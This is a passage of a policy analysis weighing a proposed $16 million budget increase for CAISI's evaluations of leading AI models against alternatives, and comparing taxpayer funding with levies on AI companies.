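Officials appraise a programme by comparing it with the alternatives, including doing nothing new. The proposed $16 million increase for CAISI is a good example because NIST has published what it expects to get for the money.

With the increase, CAISI expects to publish eight evaluations of leading models in 2027, compared with four without it. Each extra report would cost $4 million, compared with $2.75 million per report under the existing $11 million budget. By 2029 the increase would pay for seven extra reports at about $2.3 million each, close to the average of $2.2 million for the five funded by the existing budget. The early reports may cost more because CAISI has to hire people and buy equipment first. The money also pays for things other than reports, so these costs are best used to compare budgets of different sizes.

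The government could instead pay outside evaluators, who can often hire faster. This may be better for tests that use only public information, but it works less well for tests involving cyberattacks or biological threats, where evaluators may need classified information. The government could also raise CAISI's funding to $100 million, as Obernolte suggests, but he gave no estimate of what the larger sum would achieve.

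Without the increase, AI companies would still test their own models, and the British institute would test some of them too. If two of CAISI's four extra reports in 2027 repeated the British institute's work, each of the other two would effectively cost $8 million. Some repetition is useful because a second team may find mistakes, but it is worth less than testing something nobody has tested.

The strongest reason for the increase may be that it would prepare CAISI for testing that Congress might later require. Wiblin expects another alarming incident to make Congress much more willing to regulate AI. A government can pass a law in days, but it can't train dozens of evaluators that quickly. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that Congress will require government testing within five years, and that a larger CAISI could start a year sooner. The increase costs $80 million over those five years,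 so this benefit alone would justify it if the year's head start were worth more than $400 million. CAISI could get part of the benefit for less money by hiring half as many people and agreeing with outside evaluators on how to expand.

The $16 million would come to about 5 cents a year for each American. But the president also wants to cut NIST's measurement research, so much of the cost could fall on the scientists and manufacturers who use it. The same money would cover about 30 percent of that cut. AI companies would get more free testing and pay almost none of the direct cost.

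An increase to about $27 million looks worthwhile, mainly because it would prepare the government to act quickly. The case for going straight to $100 million is weaker because NIST left so much of its AI money unobligated in 2025. It would be better to approve part of the larger sum in advance and release it once CAISI has filled its new posts.

### Should taxpayers fund this research?

Supporters of public funding argue that governments can be more independent than companies. An official who finds a dangerous flaw doesn't lose a bonus if reporting it delays the model's release. Governments also have classified information about hostile states and weapons, which can help evaluators test for the right threats. And they can pay for research that protects everyone but isn't profitable for any company, such as common tests that let the public compare rival models. These arguments are strongest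 for work that the government both funds and controls, and weaker for a pooled fund that depends on the companies whose products it studies.

Opponents say governments are too slow. In June 2026, NIST was already preparing its request for the year starting in October 2027. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, approved its mathematics grant in 12 days. Governments can act faster by giving an agency a flexible fund, as DSIT is trying to do, but legislators then have less control over how the agency spends the money.

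Pay is another problem. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that experts in testing AI could easily earn more at private companies. Most of the technical jobs in CAISI's proposed expansion would pay $143,913 or $169,279 a year. Raising all 34 new salaries to $350,000 would cost about $7 million a year, less than half of the proposed increase, so the total budget isn't the main obstacle to higher pay. A bigger budget would help more if CAISI could spend it on higher salaries or, as Kratsios favours, on short appointments for people from industry.

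Political change can redirect government-funded research. CAISI has already changed its name, and $5 million of its proposed increase is for publishing evaluations and promoting AI that protects "free speech and American values". Another administration might prefer to study discrimination or job losses. Multi-year budgets protect researchers from some of these changes, but also make it harder for the government to stop funding bad research.

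Public funding can also subsidise companies that could easily pay. The $27 million requested for CAISI equals about five hours of Anthropic's average revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If CAISI tests a model for free and finds a bug that the company would have paid to fix, taxpayers have covered part of the company's costs. That is a good reason to charge for some tests, but it does little to weaken the case for public testing, because a company that chooses and pays its own examiner can influence the result.

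Governments seem best suited to classified testing, long-term research and common standards. Donors can react more quickly, and companies should pay for most of the work of making their own products reliable.

### Making AI companies pay

A levy could pay for public research without using general taxes. Governments could charge for each test, tax AI revenue or tax the chips.

| Levy | Example | Likely yield |
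|---|---|---|
| Fee for each evaluation | $3.4M for each of CAISI's eight planned reports | $27M a year |
| 0.1% of one large company's revenue | Anthropic, at its 2026 rate of $44B a year | $44M a year |
| 0.1% of US capital spending on AI | $600B in 2026 | $600M a year |

A testing fee is the closest to a normal charge for a service. American drug companies already pay fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's reviews. But CAISI also studies Chinese models, and their developers probably won't pay. A fixed fee would also be a heavier burden for a small developer than for OpenAI, and it would raise little for research that isn't tied to a particular model.

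The money raised by a tax on revenue would depend less on the number of tests, but it would rise and fall with the industry, as the fortunes of many safety donors do. The government could save some of the money in good years to avoid cutting research in bad ones. A chip tax like the one Jones suggests might slow dangerous work, but it would tax hospitals that use AI to read scans as well as companies training new models.

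Companies might respond to a levy by cutting their own spending on safety research. Suppose a company pays $40 million and cuts its internal safety budget by $15 million. The levy then adds at most $25 million of safety research, and could add less if the public programme were less productive. Letting companies subtract their own safety spending from the bill would reduce this problem but would also encourage them to relabel other work as safety.

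Unless the law sets it aside, money from a levy goes into the general budget, where a safety institute such as CAISI would still have to compete with NASA and the FBI for it. Setting the money aside gives researchers more certainty but can lock in the wrong amount. If a levy raised $600 million a year and CAISI could use only $100 million well, the other $500 million would do more good elsewhere. A sensible law would therefore guarantee a modest amount for safety research and let legislators decide each year how to spend the rest.
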